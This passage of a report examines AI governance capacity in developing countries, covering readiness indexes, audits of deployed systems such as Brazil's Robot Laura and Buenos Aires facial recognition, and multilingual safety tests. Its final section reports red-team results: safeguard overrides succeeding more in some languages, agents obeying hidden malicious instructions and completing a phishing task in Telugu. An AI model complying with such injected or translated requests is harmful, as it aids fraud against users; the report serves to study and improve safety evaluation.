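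Two forewords to the index explain these gaps differently. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme emphasises what governments lack, including money, infrastructure and people able to evaluate AI. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a funder of AI projects, thinks governments hesitate to bind companies whose technology they depend on and can't replace, and that a focus on missing capacity overlooks this. Peru has written a comprehensive binding law, so a lack of legal skill is evidently not the obstacle there. The scores don't show which explanation is right, since a government short of testers and a government short of bargaining power would both end up with weak rules. Both explanations matter for model testing, because training can fix a shortage of testers but not a lack of bargaining power.

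The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, rates how ready governments are to use AI in public services, which involves things like data management and the ability to buy AI systems. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) reports that Sub-Saharan Africa scored well below every other region in the 2025 edition. A health ministry could be very ready in this sense, with good records and a competent purchasing office, and still have nobody who can check whether a medicines chatbot gives the right dose.

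The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, counts AI policies rather than grading countries. *Governance Gaps* reports that the institute's database held 734 AI policy initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations as of 2024. Most came from high-income countries, and few anywhere were legally binding. The institute acknowledges that some countries publish less than others, so part of the difference between countries may reflect what its researchers could find.

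| Instrument | Edition | Coverage | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI governance readiness | November 2026 | 24 countries | Preparedness for the risks of frontier AI |
| AGILE Index | July 2025 | 40 countries | AI development and governance |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 2026 | 135 countries | Protection of human rights in AI policy |
| Government AI Readiness Index | 2025 | 183 countries in the 2023 edition | Governments' readiness to use AI |
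| Igarapé database | 2024 | 78 countries and regional organisations | Number and type of policy initiatives |

### Why the indexes disagree

*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares countries' scores on seven AI readiness indexes to measure how far the indexes agree. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two indexes rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no such relationship. The average correlation between pairs was 0.47 for the indexes from Oxford Insights, the International Monetary Fund, Stanford University, Tortoise Media and the OECD. Adding AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered it to 0.33.

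A later version for the Inter-American Development Bank, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), gives these two averages as "33-47%". Correlations between individual indexes vary far more widely. The Oxford and IMF indexes have a correlation of 0.93, while the Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford's index have one of −0.44, so countries that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. The percentages are correlations, not the share of countries on which the indexes agree. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can account for, which is about 22 per cent at 0.47 and 11 per cent at 0.33.

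Much of the disagreement is reasonable because the indexes measure different things. Stanford's reflects AI research, Tortoise's reflects the strength of the AI industry, and the IMF's reflects how well an economy could adapt to AI. A country can have excellent laboratories and weak protection of rights, so its rank can vary widely between indexes. In the editions Levy Yeyati used, China ranked first in AGILE, second in both Stanford's and Tortoise's indexes, 23rd in Oxford's, 29th in the IMF's and 32nd in the Global Index on Responsible AI.

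The choice of countries matters as well. The Oxford and IMF indexes cover most of the world, so both can separate very rich countries from very poor ones. Stanford's covers only 36 countries, the OECD's 44 and AGILE's 40. Two indexes could both rank Norway above Niger and still put a few dozen fairly similar countries in different orders. The scores also come from different years, between 2023 and 2025.

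Indexes can disagree even when they measure similar things. Their scores for innovation and research had an average correlation of 0.58. On governance, Oxford's scores correlated strongly with the IMF's (0.85) but hardly at all with AGILE's scores for the governance environment (0.02). Levy Yeyati blames differing definitions, old data, and researchers' reliance on whatever is easiest to count, often in English. Uruguay, for example, gets little credit for its digital public services in indexes that give more weight to patents and research papers.

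The average correlation of 0.33 may nevertheless be too low. Levy Yeyati describes the Global Index on Responsible AI as barely correlated with the others, but the paper's appendix shows that the index's governance scores have a correlation of 0.79 with Oxford's and 0.78 with the IMF's. The index's capacity scores match Oxford's about as well. Indexes whose parts match that closely are unlikely to be nearly unrelated overall.

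Rankings can also change what governments do. Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI set a target of reaching the world's top 15 in AI. Levy Yeyati warns of countries that "invest for the index" by publishing impressive strategies or opening showcase institutions. If a ranking gives points for having an AI safety institute, a government can earn them by announcing an institute and its director long before the institute tests any models.

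### What a grade means for testing a model

Even an accurate grade describes institutions and may reveal little about the people they are supposed to protect. Albayaydh and Flechais make this argument about national cybersecurity ratings and extend it to AI indexes such as AGILE. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, but a domestic worker in Amman may not know that the living-room camera is sending video to someone's phone, or where to complain. Their evidence comes mainly from earlier studies of smart homes, so it shows that such a gap can exist but does not measure how large it is for AI.

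The answers to the four red-teaming questions are a better guide to a country's ability to test models than any overall score. A yes to question 1 or 3 is good evidence that somebody in the country can test AI, because the researchers found published results. But the testers may work for a company, and the government may have no right to require their help. None of the 130 questions covers how many testers a country has, how much computing power they can use, which unreleased models they can examine or which languages they test in. Britain's institute did not get early access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, but this would not have lowered Britain's red-teaming grade even if the assessment had covered that month, because the institute's earlier published tests would still count.

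A low grade is weaker evidence than a high one, because "no" means only that the researchers found nothing in the sources they searched. Suppose Paraguay's health ministry had pharmacists question a medicines chatbot in Guaraní, found wrong doses and got the supplier to correct them. Paraguay would still get a D for red teaming if the ministry published nothing and the country had no relevant law or guidance. A donor deciding where to fund training would need to ask ministries and universities what they have tested privately before concluding that a country with a D has no testers.

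## Audits of AI systems in use, and what auditors report

An audit examines one system in one place, such as an alarm on a hospital ward or a score shown to a social worker. A country without an AI safety institute can still audit the systems it uses, so published audits are a separate measure of who checks AI. In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for the Eticas Foundation, counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

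### What the count includes

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count work as an audit only if the system is in use or close to it and the auditor examines the training data, the model's behaviour or its effects on people. They include second-party and third-party audits but exclude journalism, advocacy, policy surveys and readiness assessments of countries.

| Region | Audits they name | Related work they don't class as audits |
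|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Five: a hospital alarm in Brazil, a child-welfare score, a job-matching program, a teenage pregnancy predictor in Salta (Argentina), and facial recognition in Buenos Aires | More than a dozen assessments by a Chilean university laboratory, and a study of Colombia's welfare classification based on documents alone |
| South Asia | Three, all in India and all of commercial face or speech recognition services | A study of welfare payments, an attempted audit of a welfare database, and Eticas assessments |
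| Sub-Saharan Africa | None | Eticas assessments in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda |
| Southeast Asia | None | An Eticas assessment in Indonesia |
| Caribbean | None | None |

The table lists eight audits, but the total depends on how one counts the related work in the right-hand column. Counting each related body of work once brings the total to 13, within the range of ten to fifteen that Galdon Clavell and Magaard give for their strictest definition. Counting every system that the Chilean laboratory and Eticas assessed would bring it to more than 35. Counting only published audits of particular systems in use reduces it to three. This excludes the audits of the child-welfare score and the job-matching program, which the clients never released, and the Indian audits, which tested products on sale to anyone, not a system used in a particular office.

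The figure of 234 algorithms is also uncertain, because the researchers who compiled it often couldn't find out who ran a system or whether it was still in use. They probably missed some systems and included others that governments had abandoned. Five audits for 234 algorithms would be about 2 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the Brazilian hospital alarm is a company's product and may not be on the list.

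Galdon Clavell and Magaard contrast their count of audits with the 524 British firms that the UK government found selling AI assurance in 2024, 84 of which specialised in it. The number of firms doesn't show how many audits were published, because one firm may audit fifty systems a year and another none, and clients usually keep the results private. A fair comparison would need the number of published audits in Britain, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't give.

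Rich countries may also have fewer published audits than the size of their auditing industry suggests. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a survey in which only 37 per cent of people who described themselves as algorithmic auditors or similar had ever taken part in an audit. New York City requires employers to have hiring algorithms audited for bias every year, yet fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered had published an audit. Although the British figure is good evidence that a hospital in Leeds can easily find an auditor to hire, it is poor evidence that the public can read what the auditor found.

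### A hospital alarm in Brazil

Robot Laura is a program that warns hospital staff when a patient is getting worse. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 Brazilian hospitals and clinics. It uses a patient's last five sets of vital signs, such as temperature and blood oxygen, and details such as age, sex and ward to estimate the risk that the patient will die in hospital. Local doctors set the risk level that triggers an alarm. Patients above that level appear on a screen at the nurses' station until their vital signs recover, according to fAIr LAC, a programme on responsible AI run by the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB).

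The bank commissioned Eticas to audit the program and published the full results in Portuguese as *Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica* (IDB, 2021). The auditors interviewed the developers and hospital staff, reviewed the handling of personal data, and compared the program's predictions with what happened to patients. For the comparison, the company supplied 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil. The auditors left out seven patients under 18 because they were too few to analyse.

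| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 17.4% | 12.3% |
| Patients the program predicted would die | 31.2% | 26.2% |
| Predicted deaths that occurred | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Deaths the program failed to predict | 5.1% | 5.9% |

Laura predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe this as deliberate, since a more sensitive alarm misses fewer patients but gives more false alarms. Some of the false alarms may have been successes, because if nurses responded to an alarm and saved the patient, the prediction would be recorded as wrong.

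The auditors' most serious finding was that Laura underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39, and they recommended warning hospital staff about it. The evidence is weaker than it first appears. In that age group, 67.9 per cent of the deaths the program predicted for men occurred, compared with 39.3 per cent of those it predicted for women. A larger share of the alarms for young women were therefore false, which doesn't show that the program missed more of their deaths. The rate of missed deaths, which is the relevant measure, was outside the auditors' acceptable range for young women. But Laura missed only 11 deaths among women of all ages, so one or two patients could account for the difference. A larger sample from several hospitals would show whether the difference is real.

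The privacy findings don't depend on sample size. Laura identified patients by bed number instead of by name, so anyone who knew who was in a bed could tell whose data it was. The auditors recommended stronger login checks, encryption, and a log of everyone who opened the data. They also found that the company had not fully explained the program's limits to hospital staff, including how its accuracy varied between groups of patients.

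It is unclear whether the company acted on any of this. It had volunteered for the audit, and the IDB later wrote that the results had informed the company's team about possible improvements, but did not mention any that the team had made. The auditors had examined version 1.0, from 2017, and the company was already redesigning the product. A more certain result is that the IDB went on to publish a general guide for auditors, *Algorithmic Audit for Decision Making or Decision Support Systems* (2022).

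The bank also had an interest in the company's success. The IDB's *Laura Digital Emergency Department (Laura Digital ED) with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* records that in July 2020 the bank had approved a $160,000 project for another Laura product, which screens emergency patients. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the audit second-party in one place and third-party in another, but "second-party" is the better description because the client had this interest. The bank did publish unflattering results about a company it was supporting, which many clients would not have done.

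### A risk score for 3.9 million children

In 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a program that scores children in a country in the Southern Cone, the southernmost part of South America. Confidentiality terms prevent Galdon Clavell and Magaard from naming it. The program uses 280 variables about each child's family, home and neighbourhood, from sources such as school, criminal and child protection records. Every month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot districts, suggesting alerts for the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores. The international institution that had funded the program asked for the audit, and the auditors got unusually broad access to the data.

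The auditors found that users misunderstood what the program predicted. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the developers had trained the program to predict whether the state would place a child in a protection programme away from the family. They chose that outcome because it was the easiest of five to predict. Many abused children never enter such a programme because it has no room or nobody reports the case. The score therefore directs social workers to children who resemble past cases and away from those the authorities have always overlooked.

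The program's advertised performance was also misleading. Its developers reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which means that 94 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen child who was later separated from the family will have a higher score than a randomly chosen child who wasn't. It doesn't mean that 94 per cent of alerts are right. At the threshold the offices used, the program detected 73 per cent of the children who were later separated.

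About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated from their families, or 300 in a group of 100,000. Alerts for the top 5 per cent would cover 5,000 children in that group. If the program detected 73 per cent of the 300, the alerts would include 219 of them and miss 81. The other 4,781 alerts would be for children whom the state did not separate, so only about one alert in 23 would be for a child the program was designed to find. Some of the other children may still have needed help.

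Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the figure of 0.94 is inflated because separation is rare. Strictly speaking it isn't, since the measure compares pairs of children regardless of how common separation is. Their practical advice is still sound, because a social worker who thinks the program is 94 per cent accurate may ignore a child without an alert, and the program missed roughly one in four of the children it was meant to find.

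Indigenous children also received high scores more often than others, even though the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. Citizens received high scores 1.62 times as often as foreign children, many of whom lack a national identity number and so barely appear in the records. A child with a relative who had been through the child protection agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high score. The program also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents, although its developers had left both groups out of training and testing.

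The auditors found that scores rose as parents' education and the district's income fell. Eticas had warned, when the government announced the system, that it would work as a poverty detector. The unequal scores don't prove that the program is wrong, since the state may separate poor children from their families more often. But if it does so partly because officials visit poor families more, the program will learn that pattern and send officials back to the same families.

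Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether the ministry adopted any of the recommendations, but they assume the program is still running. Because they can't name the country, other researchers can't check their findings, and parents can't use the findings to challenge a child's score.

### Facial recognition in Buenos Aires

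The city of Buenos Aires began using facial recognition on its street cameras in April 2019 to find fugitives. The software compared passers-by with photographs of people on a national list of those wanted by the courts. An appeal judgment, the Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC's *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2023), records both sides' accounts of how the system worked. The claimants cited an official document in which the city reported bringing 1,648 people before the courts and stopping 141 who were not wanted, or about one in every 13 stops. The city blamed errors in the list and in court paperwork, and said there had been no such mistakes since it adjusted the system in September 2019.

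ODIA, an Argentine digital rights group, had brought the case in 2020. CELS, a human rights organisation, joined it and asked the court to order an expert examination. The city could not have fully explained the software by itself, because it had bought only a licence and the developer kept the source code secret.

According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the court's experts found that the system had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. Tomás Griffa, a lawyer for CELS, said in Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) that the city was also found to have obtained biometric data on several million people, when the state had about 40,000 registered fugitives. The city argued that its agreement with the national population registry also covered identity checks for prosecutors and criminal investigations. That might explain some of the data,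 but it is hard to reconcile with searches outside the list if, as Griffa said, the law allowed the system to look only for people on it.

In April 2022 Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system. La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema* traces the ruling to the detention of a woman who should not have been on the list. The city told the court that the system was not running at the time. In July the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and upheld the city's challenge to the suspension, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). But the first-instance judgment that September, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), declared the system unconstitutional, and the city lost again on appeal in April 2023.

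The system was still suspended at the end of 2025, according to *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025). No other audit described here has had such a visible effect, though the experts' findings were only part of the case. The claimants also argued that the city had switched the system on without assessing its effects on privacy.

The ruling did little to stop the technology elsewhere. Brodersen found similar systems spreading through other Argentine provinces. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) reports that the national security ministry bought a licence for Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, and that the city bought more cameras and new recognition tools. In *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, Costa points out that the 2023 judgment did not address how the city bought the software or how far trade secrecy should protect it. Another city that licenses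 a closed system could therefore face the same obstacles in examining it.

In the child-welfare case, Eticas had data on millions of children, but its clients decided whether to release the results. The claimants in Buenos Aires had no such access at first, but a judge could order an examination by the court's experts, and their findings became part of a public case.

### How reliable the count is

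Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas and have a professional interest in more audits. Galdon Clavell is also president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, as the paper discloses. Eticas produced much of the evidence, including three of the eight audits in the table and all 13 assessments in Africa and Asia. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that it found significant problems in every system it examined. That could mean that most systems have problems, but auditors decide what counts as significant, and no independent team has repeated the work.

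The count also treats unpublished audits inconsistently. It includes two confidential audits by Eticas because Galdon Clavell and Magaard knew about them, but any similar audits by consultancies in São Paulo, Johannesburg or Jakarta would be missing. Eticas could publish only one of its three audits in Latin America, so unpublished work by other firms could be substantial. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also do not describe how they searched for audits, so it is hard to tell whether they would have found a report in Indonesian or Hindi.

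Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a systematic review of online platform audits that supports the general pattern. It found that 84 per cent of the audits used Western samples and that 65 per cent of their authors worked at Western institutions. Published audits are therefore probably very rare in most developing countries. The exact number is much less certain, and the count doesn't cover private audits.

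### What practitioners say gets in their way

To find out why there are so few audits, Dias drew on the interviews with 20 practitioners from civil society groups, assurance firms and universities. Partnership on AI's assurance working group also advised on the brief.

Time and skills were two of the obstacles. Designing an evaluation and adapting it to local conditions can take months. It requires programmers, statisticians and people who understand the society in which the system operates, and often lawyers and specialists in medicine or finance. Training is expensive and courses are few. Interviewees added that public research funders tend to undervalue ethics, law and the social sciences. Strict professional standards could worsen the skills shortage, because many practitioners in developing countries entered the field by unusual routes and lack internationally recognised credentials.

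Many interviewees also saw the shortage of computing power as a major problem. Dias estimates that testing a medium or large model takes at least four to eight powerful graphics chips, and that a very large one may need dozens. The shortage matters much less for audits like the one in Brazil. An ordinary laptop can compare 2,874 predictions with their outcomes, and the auditors used a ready-made toolkit to do it. They mainly needed the records, which only the hospital or the company could provide.

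Data law can block access to those records, and some interviewees thought their countries' privacy laws conflicted with their governments' ambitions for AI. Interviewing people affected by a system avoids some of these problems but creates others, such as having to explain AI well enough for participants to give informed consent and to support those who have been through something traumatic.

Demand for AI assurance is also weak. Most developing countries have no law requiring it and few local developers who might pay for it voluntarily. One interviewee said the buyers are mainly companies with foreign clients, which need to satisfy rules such as the EU's AI Act. Governments dealing with hunger or ethnic violence have more urgent uses for their money, and some officials believe checks would slow the adoption of AI.

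Dias also lists fear of trade retaliation, inferring it from the tariff threats against the EU. The inference is plausible, but Dias doesn't attribute it to any interviewee or cite a developing country that dropped a rule for this reason.

Twenty interviews can show that an obstacle exists but not how common it is. Even if Dias had chosen the practitioners at random and half had mentioned a problem, the true share among all practitioners could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. The brief gives no such counts, only phrases such as "many interviewees" and "one interviewee". Dias also did not interview officials who buy AI systems or companies that refuse to let auditors examine theirs, and either group might have described different obstacles.

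The interviews and the Eticas count are not fully independent sources. Dias thanks two people from Eticas, including Galdon Clavell, for contributing to the brief, and both were in the working group that advised on it. The group also included staff of Microsoft and Adobe, companies whose products auditors might examine.

### Too few auditors or too few customers

Dias puts much of the emphasis on a shortage of the people, equipment and money needed for audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute that shortage to weak demand. In their view, auditors will appear when somebody pays for audits, and at present hardly anybody with power over AI systems in developing countries has to. The accounts differ partly in emphasis, since Dias also lists weak demand, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard also accept that capacity is thin. But the two accounts support different choices for a donor with a limited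 budget, who could pay to train auditors or pay for audits.

The case for funded demand rests largely on Eticas's own experience. All its projects in these regions happened because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay for them. Its 13 assessments in Africa and Asia were small and cheap, and the development teams willingly shared their code and data. In one, Eticas examined a chatbot that gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The developers had worked hard to make its answers accurate but had no structured defences against prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile instructions make a model misbehave. Teams that fixed such problems gained no certificate or advantage in bidding for contracts.

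Public spending follows the same pattern. Brazil's AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, but less than 0.5% of that, or at most about $21 million, is for oversight and governance. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also point to financial auditing, which grew into a modern profession after American securities laws created a need for it in the 1930s.

Their evidence doesn't rule out a shortage of skills, however. Galdon Clavell and Magaard explain that the funded audits were cheap because Eticas, the firm that did them, had completed several hundred audits and assessments over the past decade. A new team in Kampala or La Paz would not have that advantage. Although the projects show that a funder can buy an audit, they don't show that buying audits produces local auditors.

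Latin America already has some capacity to audit AI systems. A team from the University of Buenos Aires examined the pregnancy predictor in Salta, reconstructed its method from published information and found contaminated training data. In Chile, GobLab, the university laboratory in the table, has run a project on public algorithms since 2020, according to Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*. These cases are little evidence of whether countries with fewer universities and researchers could do the same work.

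Audits can also fail because the organisation running a system won't cooperate. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link people's records across databases. It had the money and expertise but couldn't get access, so it published its methods and human rights findings instead. New York City has plenty of auditors and a law requiring audits of hiring systems, yet few employers published the results. An auditor may need a legal right to see the system, and the public may need an enforceable right to see the report.

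A trial could help separate these causes. A development bank that finances many similar AI projects could choose some at random, pay for independent audits of them, and require the projects to give the auditors access to their systems and publish the results. It could then record who bid for the work, at what price, and whether a second team confirmed the findings. If capable local firms bid, and more did so each year, that would support Galdon Clavell and Magaard's account. If only foreign firms bid, or local audits missed faults that the second team found, the shortage of skills would be the more urgent problem. A training scheme could test the other explanation. If its graduates could audit but found no paying clients, that would be evidence of weak demand.

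The answer may differ by place and by task. Suppose a funder paid for an audit of the medicines chatbot in Asunción. A foreign firm could probably examine how the chatbot handles patients' data, but to judge its answers, the firm would also need pharmacists who understand the mix of Spanish and Guaraní that patients write in. Paraguay has such people, but they may never have tested an AI system, and it is hard to know how much training they would need until someone offers them the work.

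## Tests of model safety across languages

Researchers test how language affects a model's safety by giving it the same requests in several languages and comparing the answers. An audit of one chatbot in Asunción can't show how much of a fault comes from the language patients write in. The comparisons suggest that models are usually somewhat less safe outside English. The gap varies widely by model and task, and part of it may come from how people and programs grade the answers.

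### How the tests work

Testers start with a set of English requests, many of which ask the model to do something harmful, such as helping with tax fraud or revealing private information. They translate the requests and give the model each version. Then they mark whether each answer is acceptable, meaning that it doesn't help anyone cause harm, and whether the model refused. An answer can be acceptable without being a refusal. For example, a model asked how people get away with tax fraud might explain the penalties instead.

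Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers usually have another language model mark them. People who speak the language check the same answers, and the testers calculate how often this grader and the people disagree. If they disagree much more often in Telugu than in English, the automatic test is less trustworthy in Telugu, whatever score the tested model gets.

### The International Network's joint tests

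Most of the detailed public evidence comes from the International Network. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, and two larger exercises followed in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the first 2025 exercise, which tested ordinary conversations. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which tested agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools.

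| | Conversation test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the exercise | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | Singapore and Japan | Singapore for fraud and leaks, Britain for a separate cybersecurity part |
| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), both open-weight | A larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one, both unnamed |
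| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language, over 6,000 newly translated | 156 tasks per language, about 1,200 translated |
| Kinds of harm | Privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, attempts to override safeguards | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
| Average score | 85% and 74% of answers acceptable | 46% and 23% of tasks passed |

Singapore's institute ran the conversation test in all ten languages, wrote the marking guide and led the analysis. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese parts themselves. Canadian staff reviewed the answers in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Kenyan staff reviewed the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them.

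Kenya did more in the agent test. Its staff wrote ten new fraud tasks on scams such as phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools for them. They also translated and marked the Kiswahili material and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the exercises. Canada didn't run one either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country chose not to run models.

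Both papers credit the Kiswahili work to "Kenya AISI", although Kenya's government has not publicly named an institute. Adan and colleagues say it has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate. If they are right, Kenya has more capacity than its empty row in the census suggests.

### Conversations in ten languages

In every language, human reviewers found at least 80 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and at least 60 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model got which score. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result.

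The averages hide large differences between kinds of harm. In most languages the models were best at refusing requests to break copyright. They were worst at resisting attempts to override their safeguards, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of such attempts acceptably. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, scoring about 8 and 14 per cent lower.

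A shortage of training text doesn't explain the pattern by itself. French, which has plenty, averaged within about one percentage point of English. Japanese also has plenty, yet attempts to override one model's safeguards succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time in Japanese and about a quarter of the time in English. In Korean, 98 attempts succeeded that had failed in English, and 29 did the reverse. Results in Kiswahili depended heavily on the model, with the two models 31 percentage points apart on one kind of harm.

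Some of the differences were too subtle to show up in a count of refusals. In 21 of 496 Farsi cases, the English answer was acceptable but the Farsi one was not. When asked how to deal with a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, a model advised avoiding contact and telling the authorities in its English answer, but talking to the neighbour directly in its Farsi one.

In the Telugu tests, reviewers marked many answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question, and some were gibberish. One model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English. The Canadian reviewers thought the safest reply to most prompts would have been to admit that the model didn't understand Telugu, but the models hardly ever did this. A model can therefore get a good safety score in a language because it is too bad at that language to help a criminal. If its developer improves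 its Telugu without improving its safeguards, the score could fall.

### Agents in nine languages

In 93 of the 156 agent tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In another 38, the request was innocent but the agent came across a hidden malicious instruction, for example in a file. The other 25 were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as a request to send information to someone who shares a name with another contact. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved.

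An agent failed a harmful task if it carried out any part of it. It failed an innocent task if it refused or couldn't use the tools, so a low score can reflect incompetence as well as danger. The table gives results for the languages whose reviewers reported overall scores. Its last column is for the grader that agreed with people more often.

| Language | Larger model passed | Smaller model passed | Grader disagreed with people (fraud / leaks) |
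|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57–60% | 24% | 12% / 20% |
| French | 51% | 35% | 10% / 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% | 27% / 25% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% | 30% / 45% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% | 9% / 25% |
| Telugu | About 25 points below English | About 10 points below English | 35–40% overall |

With 156 tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the larger model's scores in French, Hindi and Kiswahili are indistinguishable. The gap between English and Korean is much more certain because the Korean team compared results task by task. An agent passed in English and failed in Korean in 50 cases, and the reverse happened in only nine.

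The model mattered more than the language. On these tasks, a Kiswahili speaker would have gained about 31 points by switching from the smaller model to the larger one, but only four to nine by switching to English. Language could still affect whether an agent refused a particular task. One Kenyan task told the agent to pose as a phone company and trick a customer into entering a mobile money PIN on a fake website. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu.

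Results for smaller groups of tasks are much less reliable. Among the 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, the larger model passed one in Mandarin, four in English and all 13 in Kiswahili. Seah and colleagues report that reviewers applied the rules differently and that some translated tools didn't work. These problems are a more likely explanation for the gap than the model being that much safer in Kiswahili.

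### How far automatic graders can be trusted

In the conversation test, the automatic grader disagreed with people on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15 per cent), followed by Mandarin, Farsi, French and Korean. The grader's most common mistake was to approve an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. It could also miss plain refusals. One Kiswahili answer began "Samahani, siwezi", or "Sorry, I can't", and the grader recorded that the model had not refused.

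An automated grader can agree with people about most answers and still miss many unsafe ones, because most answers are acceptable and easy to mark. Japan's institute published results for 800 Japanese answers about crime, privacy and copyright, of which people found 111 unacceptable. The grader caught 52 of these and missed 59, more than half, though it disagreed with people about acceptability only 7 per cent of the time. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. A tester who used this grader alone could trust its rejections but would have to treat its count of unsafe answers as a minimum.

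The two automated graders did worse when judging agents. One disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually too lenient when they made mistakes. Seah and colleagues found the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice these mistakes had the least control over the grading system, though they accept that this doesn't prove cause and effect.

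The ranking of languages is uncertain, however. Australia's analysis of the Mandarin results gives disagreement rates between 34 and 65 per cent, higher than the maximum in the paper's summary. Some national teams may have counted finer differences that the summary leaves out, such as whether an agent completed a harmful task or only started it.

For Kiswahili, reviewers' disagreement with the automatic verdicts rose from 5 per cent or less in the conversation test to about 40 per cent in the agent test. Harder tasks and different graders probably explain much of the increase. But the earlier figure may also have been too low, because reviewers in the conversation test could see the automatic verdicts while they worked, which may have nudged them towards agreement. For the agent test, the organisers kept the verdicts on a separate sheet.

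Human judgments are imperfect too. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. In the conversation test, Farsi and Telugu each had only one reviewer.

The Network's later guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, recommends checking automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample. Given the joint tests, requiring such a sample in every language tested would be reasonable. The guidance omits refusal tests and covers agents only briefly, so it gives a new team limited help with either kind of test described here.

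### Other studies of African and Indian languages

Concern about safeguards outside English goes back to 2023. *Aya Model* (2024), which introduced a multilingual model, summarises experiments from that period. They showed that a model tested and trained for safety only in English could give a safe answer in English and an unsafe one to the same request in another language. Those results are now out of date because developers have since done more safety training in other languages.

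A newer test still found a gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 35 out of 375 in total (9.3 per cent). The gap was smaller than one researchers measured on GPT-4 in late 2023.

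The overall difference from English is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among the other five languages easily could be. A program translated the requests and a small classifier marked the answers, and both may have made mistakes. The same note cites 2026 work in which filters built mainly for English became much less accurate when testers fully adapted the prompts to African languages. Such filters might miss harmful requests or block harmless ones.

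Few African projects have tested safety. Adan and colleagues examined 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa from late 2022 to 2025. Only three tested safety in several languages, and two of those were the Network's exercises. The third, Uhura, came from the African research community Masakhane and tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on questions translated from English. AfroBench covers 64 African languages, far more than any safety test mentioned here, but it measures how well models perform tasks rather than how safe they are. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) notes that safety research still focuses disproportionately on English.

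### Why translation is not enough

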